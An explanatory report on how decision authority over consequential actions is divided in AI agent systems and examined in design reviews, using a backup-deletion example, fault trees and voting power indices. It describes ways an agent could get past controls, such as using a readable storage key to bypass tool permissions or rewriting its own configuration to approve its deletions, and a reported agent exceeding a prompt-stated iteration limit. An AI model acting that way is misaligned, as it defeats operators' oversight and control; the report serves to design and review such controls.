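# Central and divided decision authority in AI systems, and how to examine it in a design review

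## How an agent system is built, and what a design review decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or a limit stops the loop. Organisations use agents to write and test software, answer customers' questions and process paperwork. Some of these jobs end in a consequential action, meaning an action outside the system that is costly or hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion. Every system that can take such actions has a way of deciding whether each one goes ahead, using either a single component or several that must each play a part.

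Decision authority is the power to decide whether a consequential action happens. A component that is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing something other than what its operators want) can do as much damage as its authority allows, which is a reason to divide authority among several components. But dividing authority takes time and money and can fail, so engineers need to know when it is worthwhile and whether a design actually does it. The least expensive time to ask is at the design review, a meeting where engineers examine a proposed design against stated requirements before anyone builds or changes the system. Participants first need to know what happens inside an agent system between a request and its effect.

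### One request, from goal to result

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software around the model, which this report also calls the "runtime". They read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all built for programming, and found seven subsystems in each: the central loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of further agents, and extensions. Some developers reduce one or another of these almost to nothing. A tool is a function that the runtime runs when the model requests it, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The runtime doesn't have to be large. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working agent, Ark, in 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which make up its central loop.

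Suppose an employee tells an agent that the shared drive is almost full and asks it to clear out the old project backups. The employee has decided on the goal but left two things open for a later step to settle: which backups count as old, and whether to delete them or move them to cheaper storage.

A language model retains nothing between calls, so before each call the runtime must assemble everything the model will see. Valente describes this text, the context, as consisting of a system prompt (standing instructions on the model's role, tools and rules), the task, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. The runtime therefore decides what the model can take into account. If a note marked "keep for the court case" is in a folder that never reaches the context, it cannot affect the model's choice. On long tasks, the history outgrows the space available. Seven of the eleven systems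 in Barbaste and colleagues' study then have a language model summarise the earlier part, and the summary can lose the note too. Some agents also carry memory from one session to the next. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a background agent maintains this memory, whereas in Google's Gemini CLI, a background agent proposes additions, which go to an inbox for the user to review.

The model now answers with text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "delete" and the path of a folder. It has decided what "old" means and chosen to delete the files rather than move them, but the files stay where they are unless the runtime runs the tool. Some designs add a step before this one. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a self-critique phase before it acts, which gives it another chance to catch a mistake but keeps the choice inside the same loop.

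The permission check, if there is one, comes between the proposal and its effect. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes it as an optional step in which the runtime asks the user before running a sensitive tool. The paper's reason for leaving it out is that an agent working unattended frees the developer for other things. Practice varies widely, and the same proposed deletion could be checked by a rule, a second model or a person, or not at all, depending on the product. Codex CLI compares each command with written rules that allow it, forbid it or send it for approval. A separate model session can then assess the exact action, and a timeout or a malformed answer counts as a refusal. OpenHands, an open-source agent, can have the model rate the risk of its own action, combine that rating with those of other analysers and use the highest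 risk rating. Pi, a deliberately small agent, runs its built-in tools with no check because, its developers argue, users would easily mistake a partial safeguard inside the program for a real security boundary.

When an agent loop includes a policy check, the check's position matters. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a generic agent loop in pseudocode. In this loop, the runtime repairs the model's proposed step if it violates policy, then executes the result if it is a tool call. The repair is presumably meant to make the step comply, but the pseudocode has no second check, so the component that repairs the step also makes the final decision about what runs.

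To delete anything, the runtime must show the storage service that it has permission by presenting a credential, such as a password, a key or a short-lived access token. Alenezi recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context and tying every action to an identifiable user, service or agent role. As long as only the runtime holds the key, the model's proposals have to pass through the runtime. If the agent can read a file containing the key and has a tool for running arbitrary commands, the model can write its own call to the storage service, and a permission rule written for the "delete" tool would not apply to that call. The storage service also has some decision authority, since it accepts or refuses the credential and may keep deleted files recoverable for a time, which would make the deletion less consequential.

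The tool's output then goes into memory and the loop repeats until the model returns a request to finish or the runtime reaches its iteration limit. It matters whether that limit is enforced in code or only stated in the prompt. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar loops in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. CodeScribe enforced its limits in code. The second system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, stated them only in the prompt; its writing phases frequently ran over, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. The prompt-only loop had just three runs, so the comparison shows that such overruns happen but gives little evidence of how often. In Valente's Ark, the cap on iterations is in the code, while the rule that the model must read a file before changing it is in the system prompt.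 A reviewer has to check whether each rule is enforced in code or only stated in a prompt, because a prompt influences the model but the model still chooses whether to comply.

### Orchestrators, workers and shared memory

Many systems have more than one agent. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns each part to another agent, called a worker, and combines the results. For the backups, an orchestrator might send one worker to list the folders, a second to find out which projects have closed, and a third to do the deleting.

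Each of these hand-overs involves choices about tools and information. In Claude Code's coordinator mode, according to Barbaste and colleagues, workers may use 16 tools, including ones that edit files and run shell commands, so a worker can act on its own as well as advise. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, gives a worker only tools that its parent also has, and then removes six more. OpenCode passes on a parent's prohibitions but not its permissions. Agents may also share a memory. In one Hermes mode, workers, a verifier and an agent that assembles the final answer coordinate by posting structured comments to one database. If the worker that checks project status writes "closed" there by mistake, the deleting worker may assume the project is closed.

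Someone or something also has to decide whether to delegate at all. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of 13 coding agents, found five that could explicitly start further agents. Each used a different mechanism, and they varied in who controls the decision to delegate. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Hu (2026) examined 70 projects in March 2026, nearly all of them open source. Thirty per cent had a single agent, 18.6 per cent had an orchestrator with workers, and 5.7 per cent had a swarm without a central coordinator. The rest used other forms of delegation, several of them also hierarchical. Hu acknowledges that closed industrial systems may look different.

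### Five arrangements of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful vocabulary for these designs. It defines five arrangements to compare their performance, and finds that the best one depends on the task. In the table, A, B and C are agents that work on the task, and O is an orchestrator.

| Arrangement | How the work proceeds | Who may message whom |
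|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one loop | No messages between agents |
| Independent agents with an aggregator | A, B and C work separately; an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote | A → aggregator, B → aggregator, C → aggregator |
| Orchestrator with workers | O assigns parts, collects results and may start another round | O ↔ A, O ↔ B, O ↔ C |
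| Peers | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, B ↔ C |
| Hybrid | O directs the work, and workers may also consult one another to a limited extent | O ↔ A, O ↔ B, O ↔ C, plus some pairs such as A ↔ B |

The arrangements differ in how many model calls they need. If an agent takes up to *k* steps and each step needs one call, a single agent makes about *k* calls and *n* independent agents make about *nk*. An orchestrator that runs *r* rounds with *n* workers needs on the order of *rnk* calls, and *n* peers that debate for *d* rounds need on the order of *dnk*. The arrangements also differ in how many communication channels they have. Ten workers under an orchestrator have ten channels, while ten peers have 45, one for each pair.

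A list of who may message whom, which design documents tend to feature, does not show who can cause a deletion. Kim and colleagues' definition of an agent system includes an orchestration policy separate from the message list. The policy covers how the orchestrator combines the workers' outputs, whether it can override their decisions, whether memory persists between rounds and when the work stops. Two systems with the same star-shaped diagram can thus differ completely in what the central agent can do. An agent's power also depends on its credentials. Suppose that A, B and C are peers who are supposed to agree before any backup is deleted, but only C holds the key to the storage service. Unless the runtime checks for agreement before it runs C's command, C can delete the folder while the others are still debating. Alenezi therefore wants designers to specify which agents can commit external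 actions and when a human must approve.

### One shared goal or several standing tasks

Message lists also leave out each agent's purpose. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes four typical settings within one organisation. Two of them, the single agent and the central orchestrator with specialised delegates, match arrangements in the table. The other two have no central controller and differ in their agents' goals.

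In a "collaborative swarm", all agents share one high-level goal. They divide the work, communicate often and build a joint result. For example, several agents with different specialisms might troubleshoot one equipment failure. In a "distributed autonomous task force", each agent has its own ongoing task. A company might run one agent for personnel, one for finance and one for IT support, which exchange messages only when their work overlaps. Each agent starts with incomplete information about the network and may have to discover the others.

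A reviewer should therefore look for different problems in a swarm and in a task force. Agents in a swarm can reinforce one another's errors as they work towards a single answer. A task force can cause harm even when every agent does its own job correctly. For example, an IT agent that must always keep the shared drive below 80 per cent full has good reason to delete old backups, while a finance agent that must preserve seven years of records has good reason to keep them. If the IT agent can delete backups without the finance agent's agreement, its task will prevail. Reid and colleagues rate the task force as the most exposed of the four settings to such conflicts between individual and common aims.

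### The design review

Engineers hold a design review once a proposal is detailed enough to criticise and before it is hard to change. Large aerospace programmes commonly hold at least two, a preliminary review before detailed design work and a critical one before manufacture. A software team may hold a single meeting over a written design document. Changes to a running system also need a review. In agent systems, even very small changes can matter, such as giving a worker one more tool, broadening a credential, or switching off an approval step in a configuration file. A new version of the model also needs a review because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it can alter the behaviour of a whole multi-agent system even if nothing else in the design changes.

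Attendance at a design review varies between organisations. Usually the designers present the design, and the people who will build and operate the system question them. If the system can take consequential actions, the review should also include a security engineer, someone responsible for the money or data at stake, and at least one reviewer from outside the project, preferably as chair.

Reviewers need the documents some days before the review. The requirements come first, because reviewers examine the design against them. They can test "no single agent can permanently delete a backup less than seven years old" against a diagram, but "the system shall be safe" gives them very little to work with. They also need the component diagram, the list of tools, a list of credentials with their holders, the permission rules, the prompts, an analysis of likely failures and a test plan. Alenezi's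 checklist for business systems helps identify what else they need. It covers ten areas of control and pairs each with a way to verify it and a kind of evidence, such as records of policy decisions and approvals for the permission check, or access logs for credentials. Much of that evidence exists only after a system has run, so at a first review the designers can only show how they will produce it. The checklist also draws partly on vendors' descriptions of their own products, so it is more a guide to current practice than proof that the controls work.

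Documents alone are not enough to review a system that already exists. Hu read the source code and found that several projects that had appeared to support deep chains of delegation actually limited their depth or blocked recursion. In those cases the code was more restrictive than it had appeared, but another system's code could be less restrictive than its description, and a reviewer who reads only the description can't tell.

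Reviewers can accept a design, accept it with conditions, or reject it and send it back for rework. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a test. For example, a named engineer might have to move the storage key out of the agent's reach before launch and demonstrate that the agent can no longer use it. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, separates identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how serious it is, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. Reid and colleagues cover only the first two, arguing that the third depends on the organisation and use. A design review must also include the third, because the reviewers have to decide whether the system may go ahead.

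## What counts as decision authority

To check that no single agent can permanently delete a recent backup, reviewers must first agree on what having that power means. One agent may write the delete command, another may approve it, and an engineer may be able to switch both off. Decision authority could lie with any of them. Reviewers get usable answers from the definition only if they apply it to one class of action at a time. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, take this approach to research teams: one participant may generate a hypothesis while others select it for study, authorise the experiment and stop it.

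A class of action is best defined by its effect. "Permanent loss of a backup less than seven years old" covers the delete tool, a shell command that overwrites the files, and a storage rule that makes them expire after 30 days. A class named after the delete tool would miss the other two. The class should also be narrow enough that the same components decide every case in it. If a manager must approve payments above £10,000 and nobody checks smaller ones, large and small payments are separate classes.

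*AuthorityLens* (2026) illustrates the definition with three versions of a banking system. In version A, the case handler has no access to payments, so the system cannot compensate a client. In version B, the case handler can pay directly, so it can compensate a client on its own. Version C enforces a separation so that no single participant should be able to do this. The case handler could be equally good at judging claims in all three versions and differ only in its authority over payments.

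### What decision authority is not

Capability is what a component can do if nothing stops it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model prompted to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid order to a broker. If the runtime blocks every order from that agent, that capability gives it no authority over trades. Conversely, a ten-line script that empties a folder every Sunday has almost no capability but complete authority over the folder's contents.

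Access permission is closer to authority, and engineers often treat them as the same thing. Miller and Shapiro separate them in *Paradigm Regained* with an example. Alice has permission to read a password file, and she sends Bob copies of the text. Bob has no permission to read the file, but he has the authority to read it, which in their sense means he can cause the effect. Similarly, a worker in the backup system that lists closed projects might hold no storage key, but it decides what is lost if another worker deletes whatever is on the list.

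A table of permissions shows only the outer limit of each component's authority. According to Miller and Shapiro, the arrangement of permissions can reliably show that a component lacks an authority, but otherwise shows only that the component might have it, and anything more precise depends on how the programs behave. If no chain of messages and keys connects a worker to the storage service, reviewers can conclude that the worker has no authority over it. If a chain exists, they have to find out what each component along it does with what it receives.

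How a program receives access matters too. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command *cp* receives two file names and needs the user's full access to files to open them. With *cat*, the user's shell can open the two files and pass on only those, so *cat* needs no other access. An agent with a folder path and a general storage key resembles *cp*, while an agent with a short-lived token for one folder resembles *cat*.

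Influence makes a decision more or less likely without settling it. A monthly chart of storage costs may make a manager more inclined to delete backups, but the manager can still check the folders and decide to keep the backups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, and adds that a system may influence the person who holds the decision rights. Influence gradually becomes authority as that person stops exercising independent judgement.

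An agent's decision authority does not depend on how many messages it handles. A compliance agent that receives one message a month still has a veto if it can block a deletion, while an agent that relays every status update may have no say over deletions.

Legal responsibility can also fall on someone who decided nothing. A company might make its operations manager answerable for whatever its agents do overnight, when the manager is asleep and cannot intervene. Zheng and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's recommendations can similarly end up responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

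Authority can also be confused with autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them. A spam filter works all day without supervision, but its authority is limited to choosing a folder for each message.

### Five powers

Decision authority over a class of action consists of several powers, which one component may hold together or several may hold separately.

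| Power | What its holder can do | Example from the backup system |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put a specific action forward | An agent names a folder to delete |
| Select | Choose which proposal goes ahead | An orchestrator chooses deletion over cheaper storage |
| Veto | Stop an action, without being able to bring one about | A policy gate, which applies stated rules and proposes nothing itself, refuses to delete folders needed for a court case |
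| Execute | Make the action take effect | The runtime presents the storage key and sends the command |
| Change the rules or components | Alter the permissions, prompts, credentials, models or code on which the other powers depend | An engineer edits the permission file or installs a new model |

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) give a similar list in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divide an organisation's decisions into initiation, ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation and monitoring. They hypothesise that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation, so that nobody has exclusive control of a whole decision. Small firms can instead make the decision-makers the owners, who then bear the losses themselves. This alternative is not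 available for software, because an AI agent loses nothing if it deletes a backup that is later needed.

Monitoring is not one of the five powers because watching an action does not determine whether it happens. Zheng and colleagues observe that a critic agent may identify a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. Its findings affect later actions only if the critic also has a veto or someone with the power to change the system acts on them.

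How much control each power gives depends on who holds the others. A selector can choose only among the proposals it receives, so a component that is the only proposer limits what can be decided. A component with a veto may be able to get the one version it wants by refusing all others. The component that executes can act alone if nothing checks its commands against an approval, as with the peer that held the only storage key. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture that stores the decision record, the instruction to execute and the observed action as separate objects, so a runtime cannot treat a successful command as proof that someone authorised it.

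The power to change the rules or components can override the other four. Suppose an agent may only propose deletions, a person selects among them, a policy gate can veto them, and a separate program holds the storage key. If the agent can also write to the configuration file, it can list itself as the approver, remove the rule that protects recent backups, and then submit its proposal. The gate and the key-holding program work as designed, but they follow the new configuration, so the deletion goes ahead. None of the other four powers over deletions would let the agent rewrite the configuration.

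Engineers can protect the configuration the same way they protect the backups. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as an action that itself requires authority, so a design can require different people to propose and approve the change. But someone can also change that requirement, so reviewers have to trace who can change each rule until they reach people outside the system, such as the administrator of the company's cloud account.

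*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws a related conclusion from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give an order and the probability that people will obey it. It argues that this gap remains with AI agents, and that it now matters most in the authority to design and configure them. Part of the argument is that an agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake, but an agent could still seek a broader credential simply to make its assigned task easier. Reviewers should therefore check whether agents, as well as engineers, can change the configuration. Eslami and Yu's *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes five levels of agency, starting with fixed control laws. At the highest level, the AI creates new control architectures and objectives while the system is running, so the agent itself has the power to change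 the system.

The power to change the system has limits. It cannot restore a permanently deleted file, and a change that takes a day to deploy cannot stop a payment that leaves within a second.

### Formal and real authority

A design document shows who has the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and calls effective control over decisions real authority. It explains the difference with a model of a human superior and a human subordinate.

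The pair can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Investigation takes effort. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project that he likes best. This is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that reflects how far their interests coincide. She is free to refuse, but refusing gains her nothing and choosing for herself would be a gamble, so she approves. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can therefore expect

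*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The superior has formal authority over every decision, but if *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, for example, she makes 20 per cent of them herself. In 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9) she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, and in the remaining 8 per cent nothing happens.

In the model, the superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, so she checks less as the subordinate becomes better informed or as their interests move closer together. Aghion and Tirole also find that real authority passes to subordinates when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A competent assistant to a busy manager can therefore gain control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for liability rules that consider real authority, under which a director or parent company would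 be more liable when it has fewer activities to oversee.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not explicitly consider decision-makers that are adaptive, probabilistic models. The part about information still applies well when a person has to approve an agent's proposals. The person may see only a folder path and a sentence of explanation, while the agent has already searched the folders, and the person may not have time to check. A second model acting as reviewer also depends on what the runtime puts in its context. By contrast, a policy gate with fixed rules checks every proposal the same way. But it can test only the information it receives, so a false entry saying "project closed" will get past it.

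Aghion and Tirole's account of effort applies poorly to AI systems. In their model, a subordinate investigates more thoroughly when he expects to get his way, which is one of their main reasons for delegating. This incentive does not apply to a language model with fixed instructions, although refusals could affect its later searches through memory or further training. Checking an AI agent closely takes time and money, but it need not discourage initiative as it would with an employee. The case for delegating to software therefore has to rest more on speed and cost.

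Two further assumptions are too favourable to AI agents. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it, because a blind recommendation could hurt him too. A language model may confidently propose an action without knowing the facts, and it bears none of the loss. Their basic model also assumes that the superior gains on average from approving the subordinate's choice, but approving the deletion of an unknown backup could be much worse than waiting.

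Aghion and Tirole suggest a remedy in a footnote about a case where one possible project would harm the superior. If the subordinate has "hard" information, which the superior can verify at no cost, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A policy gate could likewise refuse every deletion until the agent supplies a closure record that the gate can check against the company's project register. A worker's written assurance that the project has closed would be "soft" information, which the gate cannot verify.

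### Control inside and outside the model

Ordinary code, people or the learned model may hold a power. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), Sainburg and Weinreb argue that where control resides is the decisive variable in agent design. They use "control" to mean the mechanisms that turn a model's predictions into actions and correct those actions as results come in. These include setting goals, enforcing permissions, storing memory, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors. Engineers can place these functions in the runtime and in human institutions, or train the model to perform them.

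Sainburg and Weinreb start with how language models acquire their abilities. A model learns to predict text, and because much text records how people solved problems, it gains considerable competence without acting in the world. The model and its runtime communicate only through text and structured commands. Sainburg and Weinreb call this boundary the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body. Brains have no such boundary, because their capacity for prediction developed to aid control and remains connected to movement, memory and the senses.

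Sainburg and Weinreb use the comparison with brains to show that the boundary is a design choice with benefits and drawbacks. They do not conclude that AI should imitate brains. Engineers can log and restrict whatever crosses the boundary, but the same model may be reliable or erratic depending on how the runtime formats its prompts and memory. Sainburg and Weinreb describe three pathways, which they regard as regions of a continuous range.

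Bounded services keep control mostly outside the model. The model plans, forecasts or checks work, and people decide what to do with the results. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is one such proposal. The claimed benefit is useful intelligence without a system that acts persistently on its own. However, a model that cannot act may still influence decisions through its advice by shaping what people believe and which options they consider, and people may come to rely on it too heavily to check it effectively.

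Cartesian agents, the tool-using agents common today, divide control between a learned model and an engineered runtime. Developers can build them quickly, swap their parts and monitor what passes between model and tools. However, these agents are sensitive to small changes in the runtime, lose information at the boundary between model and runtime, and accumulate errors over long tasks.

Integrated agents learn to control more of their own behavior, including when to seek information, what to remember and when to stop. Sainburg and Weinreb expect these agents to cope better where the environment gives plentiful feedback and conditions change. They also expect the agents to be harder to constrain or audit, because fewer important decisions pass through a point where outside software could block them. For now, integrated agents need a lot of data and engineering and are less widely deployed.

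These trade-offs come from a conceptual argument, not from experiments comparing the pathways, and Sainburg and Weinreb leave the question of which one will prevail to future evidence. They also expect training to move control into the model over time. The location of control determines what evidence a reviewer can examine. Engineers can read a permission rule in code, but they can only infer from a model's behaviour whether it has learned to ask before deleting. Location does not show whether authority is central or divided, because all control could lie outside the model and still belong to one administrator.

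*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) holds that a system has true agency only if it has internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. By that standard, some products sold as agents may be only automation. Whether a system counts as an agent does not affect its decision authority, since a program with no goals of its own can still send a payment.

### Four hard cases

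A router reads each request and picks an agent to answer it. If all the agents behind it have the same tools, rules and behaviour, its choice does not affect whether a deletion happens. If only one of them can reach the storage service, the router can effectively veto a deletion by sending the request to another agent. It has even more authority if it also chooses who reviews a proposal and one reviewer is known to be lenient. Sainburg and Weinreb count routing among the control functions of the runtime. Trumpler and colleagues associate the power to allocate and coordinate tasks with the highest degree of influence over a system. This is convincing for an orchestrator, but a simple router has authority only to the extent that its destinations differ.

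Suppose an adviser recommends deletions and a manager has accepted every recommendation for a year. The manager may be approving without looking, in which case the adviser has real authority. Or the adviser may have learned what the manager refuses and stopped suggesting it, in which case the manager's judgement still governs the outcome. Aghion and Tirole propose counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but recognise that the count has to allow for this self-censorship. Reviewers can insert a recommendation that the manager ought to reject, which can help them tell the two cases apart. They should also ask whether the manager can refuse. According to Zheng and colleagues, approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks and override the recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably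 improved how well people and AI perform together.

A summariser may neither propose nor approve anything, but it chooses what the decider sees. It can lose the court-case note, and nobody can select a proposal it leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to a similar case, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. A summariser's authority depends on whether the decider has another way to get the facts. It has some influence if the decider regularly opens the original files or a policy gate checks the list of court cases independently. If the decider sees only the summary, the summariser can settle the matter by omission, even though it has no formal authority.

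The last case is a single model that acts as proposer, reviewer and executor. If all three roles are prompts in one session with one set of tools, the design has one component, because role prompts, like other prompts, do not enforce anything by themselves. Running the roles in three sessions helps only if the runtime also gives them different powers. If all three sessions hold the storage key, there are three independent ways to delete a backup, which *AuthorityLens* calls "authority replication" as opposed to "authority separation".

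Suppose instead that the proposer has no key and the executor accepts only commands that the reviewer has approved. The three sessions then hold separate powers, and a malicious instruction that reaches only the proposer cannot cause a deletion without the reviewer's approval. But the sessions still share one set of learned weights, so a misunderstanding of what "closed" means could lead the proposer to suggest the wrong folder and the reviewer to approve it. Whoever supplies the model can also change all three sessions with a single update. A design review should therefore treat the sessions as three components when examining which can act alone, but as one when examining the effects of a fault in the model or a change to it.

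## Measuring how concentrated authority is

To measure how concentrated authority over an action is, reviewers need to find out which groups of components could carry it out on their own. Mathematicians have studied the same question about parliaments and committees since the 1940s, and most of their definitions also apply to software. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described games in which each group of players "either wins outright or is completely impotent". Consequential actions fit this description. For example, a group of components either can delete a backup on its own or cannot.

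### Decisive sets, vetoes and dictators

A decisive set is a group of components that can together cause a given action whatever the other components do, but can no longer do so if any member withdraws. Voting theorists call this a minimal winning coalition. An action can have several decisive sets of different sizes. Once reviewers have listed them all, they know every group that can cause the action, because any such group contains at least one decisive set.

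The list also shows which components can block the action. A component that belongs to every decisive set can block it by not taking part. If that component cannot also bring the action about alone, it holds a veto. The lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games* give the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as examples. A component that belongs to no decisive set has no authority over the action, and *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) calls such a voter "null".

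A dictator is decisive alone, and nothing passes without it, so the only decisive set is the dictator by itself. The lecture notes require only that a dictator can win alone, which allows several dictators at once. Several dictators would be strange in a parliament, where two could pass contradictory laws, but they are easy to build in software. If three sessions each hold the storage key, for example, any of them can act alone and none can block the others. Reviewers should record separately which components can act alone and which can block others.

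Machover and Terrington (2014), in *Mathematical structures of simple voting games*, use a broad definition that covers two further cases. In one, the components cannot bring the action about even if they all cooperate, as in the banking system that had no way to compensate a client. In the other, the action happens even if nobody does anything. For example, once a storage rule that makes files expire after 30 days is in place, the only authority left is the power to stop it. The usual definition in voting theory excludes both cases, but both can occur in a design review.

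### Listing the decisive sets from a design

Engineers have a method for making such a list. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and traces its causes back to basic events at the bottom of the tree. It joins causes with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of basic events that results in the top event. If the top event is an action and the basic events are what each component does to bring it about, the minimal cut sets are the decisive sets.

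Suppose the backup system has three agents. A worker proposes deletions, a checker approves or refuses them, and a maintenance agent manages the storage settings. A small program holds the storage key and deletes a folder only if the worker has proposed the deletion and the checker has approved it. The class of action is the permanent loss of a backup less than seven years old.

Working backwards, reviewers find two immediate causes of such a loss. The program may delete the folder, which requires both the worker and the checker, or an expiry rule may remove it, and the maintenance agent can set that rule alone. If *W*, *C* and *M* stand for the worker, the checker and the maintenance agent each doing its part, then

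loss = (*W* and *C*) or *M*.

The decisive sets are {*W*, *C*} and {*M*}. If the maintenance agent could also overwrite files with the checker's approval, reviewers would list {*M*, *C*} too, then strike it out because *M* is enough without *C*. Because *M* can act alone, the design fails the requirement that no single agent can permanently delete a recent backup. Anyone who inspected only the delete tool would have missed this and concluded that every deletion takes two agents.

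The designers then change the storage service so that it refuses any expiry rule that the checker has not approved. Now

loss = (*W* and *C*) or (*M* and *C*),

and the decisive sets are {*W*, *C*} and {*M*, *C*}. The checker belongs to both, so it has a veto, but it cannot delete anything alone.

Neither list includes the program that holds the key, although the worker can't delete anything without it. This follows from NASA's "No Miracles" rule, under which the analyst assumes that a component operates normally if its normal operation would let a fault through. The program will carry out any deletion that the worker and the checker agree on, so reviewers can't count on it to refuse. If they also want to know what happens when someone tampers with the program, they should add it as a component. It then forms a decisive set by itself because it holds the key.

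Reviewers need to state where they drew the system's boundary and how finely they divided it, since these choices change the answer. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes a system's external boundary from its limit of resolution, the smallest parts that the analyst treats separately. In its example, someone who can't hear a telephone ring needs to examine little beyond the instrument, while someone who hears static has to look much further out. If the backup system's boundary includes the administrator of the cloud account, who can delete any folder from a console, the administrator alone is a third decisive set. On resolution, NASA finds that analysts more often make a fault tree too deep than too shallow.

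A fault tree also yields minimal path sets, the smallest sets of events that engineers must prevent to rule out the top event. With the administrator included, the backup system has two such sets. One contains the checker and the administrator, and the other contains the worker, the maintenance agent and the administrator. If every member of either set refuses to take part, the backup survives no matter what the other components do. Reviewers can use these sets to decide which components most need testing and protection.

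Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, match a winning coalition to a path set and a blocking coalition to a cut set. They follow reliability theory, where "winning" means that a system keeps working. This report reverses the matching because "winning" here means that an unwanted action happens.

### The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

Power indices condense a list of decisive sets into one number for each component. Shapley and Shubik proposed theirs in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), partly because voting rules can conceal a bias that the people who wrote them neither intended nor suspected. For example, if three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and the quota is 51, any two can pass a measure. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) points out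 that the voter with a weight of 2 is therefore as important as the others.

The corrected backup design is equivalent to a weighted vote with a quota of 4, in which the checker has 3 votes, the worker 2 and the maintenance agent 1. The checker can reach the quota with either the worker (5 votes) or the maintenance agent (4 votes), but the worker and the maintenance agent together have only 3 votes. The worker and the maintenance agent therefore have equal power, even though the worker has twice as many votes.

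Both indices count a component's swings, the cases in which a group cannot bring about the action without that component but can with it. Lionel Penrose devised the Banzhaf index in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. It counts swings over all possible groups of the other components. The checker has three swings, because it can join the worker, the maintenance agent, or both. The worker and the maintenance agent each have one swing, when they join the checker alone. Of the five swings, the checker's share is therefore 3/5, and the other two components have 1/5 each.

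In general, if component *i* has η*ᵢ* swings and there are *n* components, the absolute index is

β*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ* / 2^(*n* − 1).

This is the probability that *i* decides the outcome if each of the others independently agrees or refuses with probability 1/2. It is 3/4 for the checker and 1/4 for each of the other two agents. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the shares.

The Shapley-Shubik index covers every order in which the components could agree one after another. A component's score is the share of those orders in which its agreement first brings the total up to the quota.

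| Order of agreement | Running total up to the quota | Component credited |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, worker, maintenance agent | 3, 5 | Worker |
| Checker, maintenance agent, worker | 3, 4 | Maintenance agent |
| Worker, checker, maintenance agent | 2, 5 | Checker |
| Worker, maintenance agent, checker | 2, 3, 6 | Checker |
| Maintenance agent, checker, worker | 1, 4 | Checker |
| Maintenance agent, worker, checker | 1, 3, 6 | Checker |

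The checker gets 4/6 and each of the other two gets 1/6. The general formula is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!,

where the sum runs over every group *S* that *i* swings and |*S*| is the number of components in the group.

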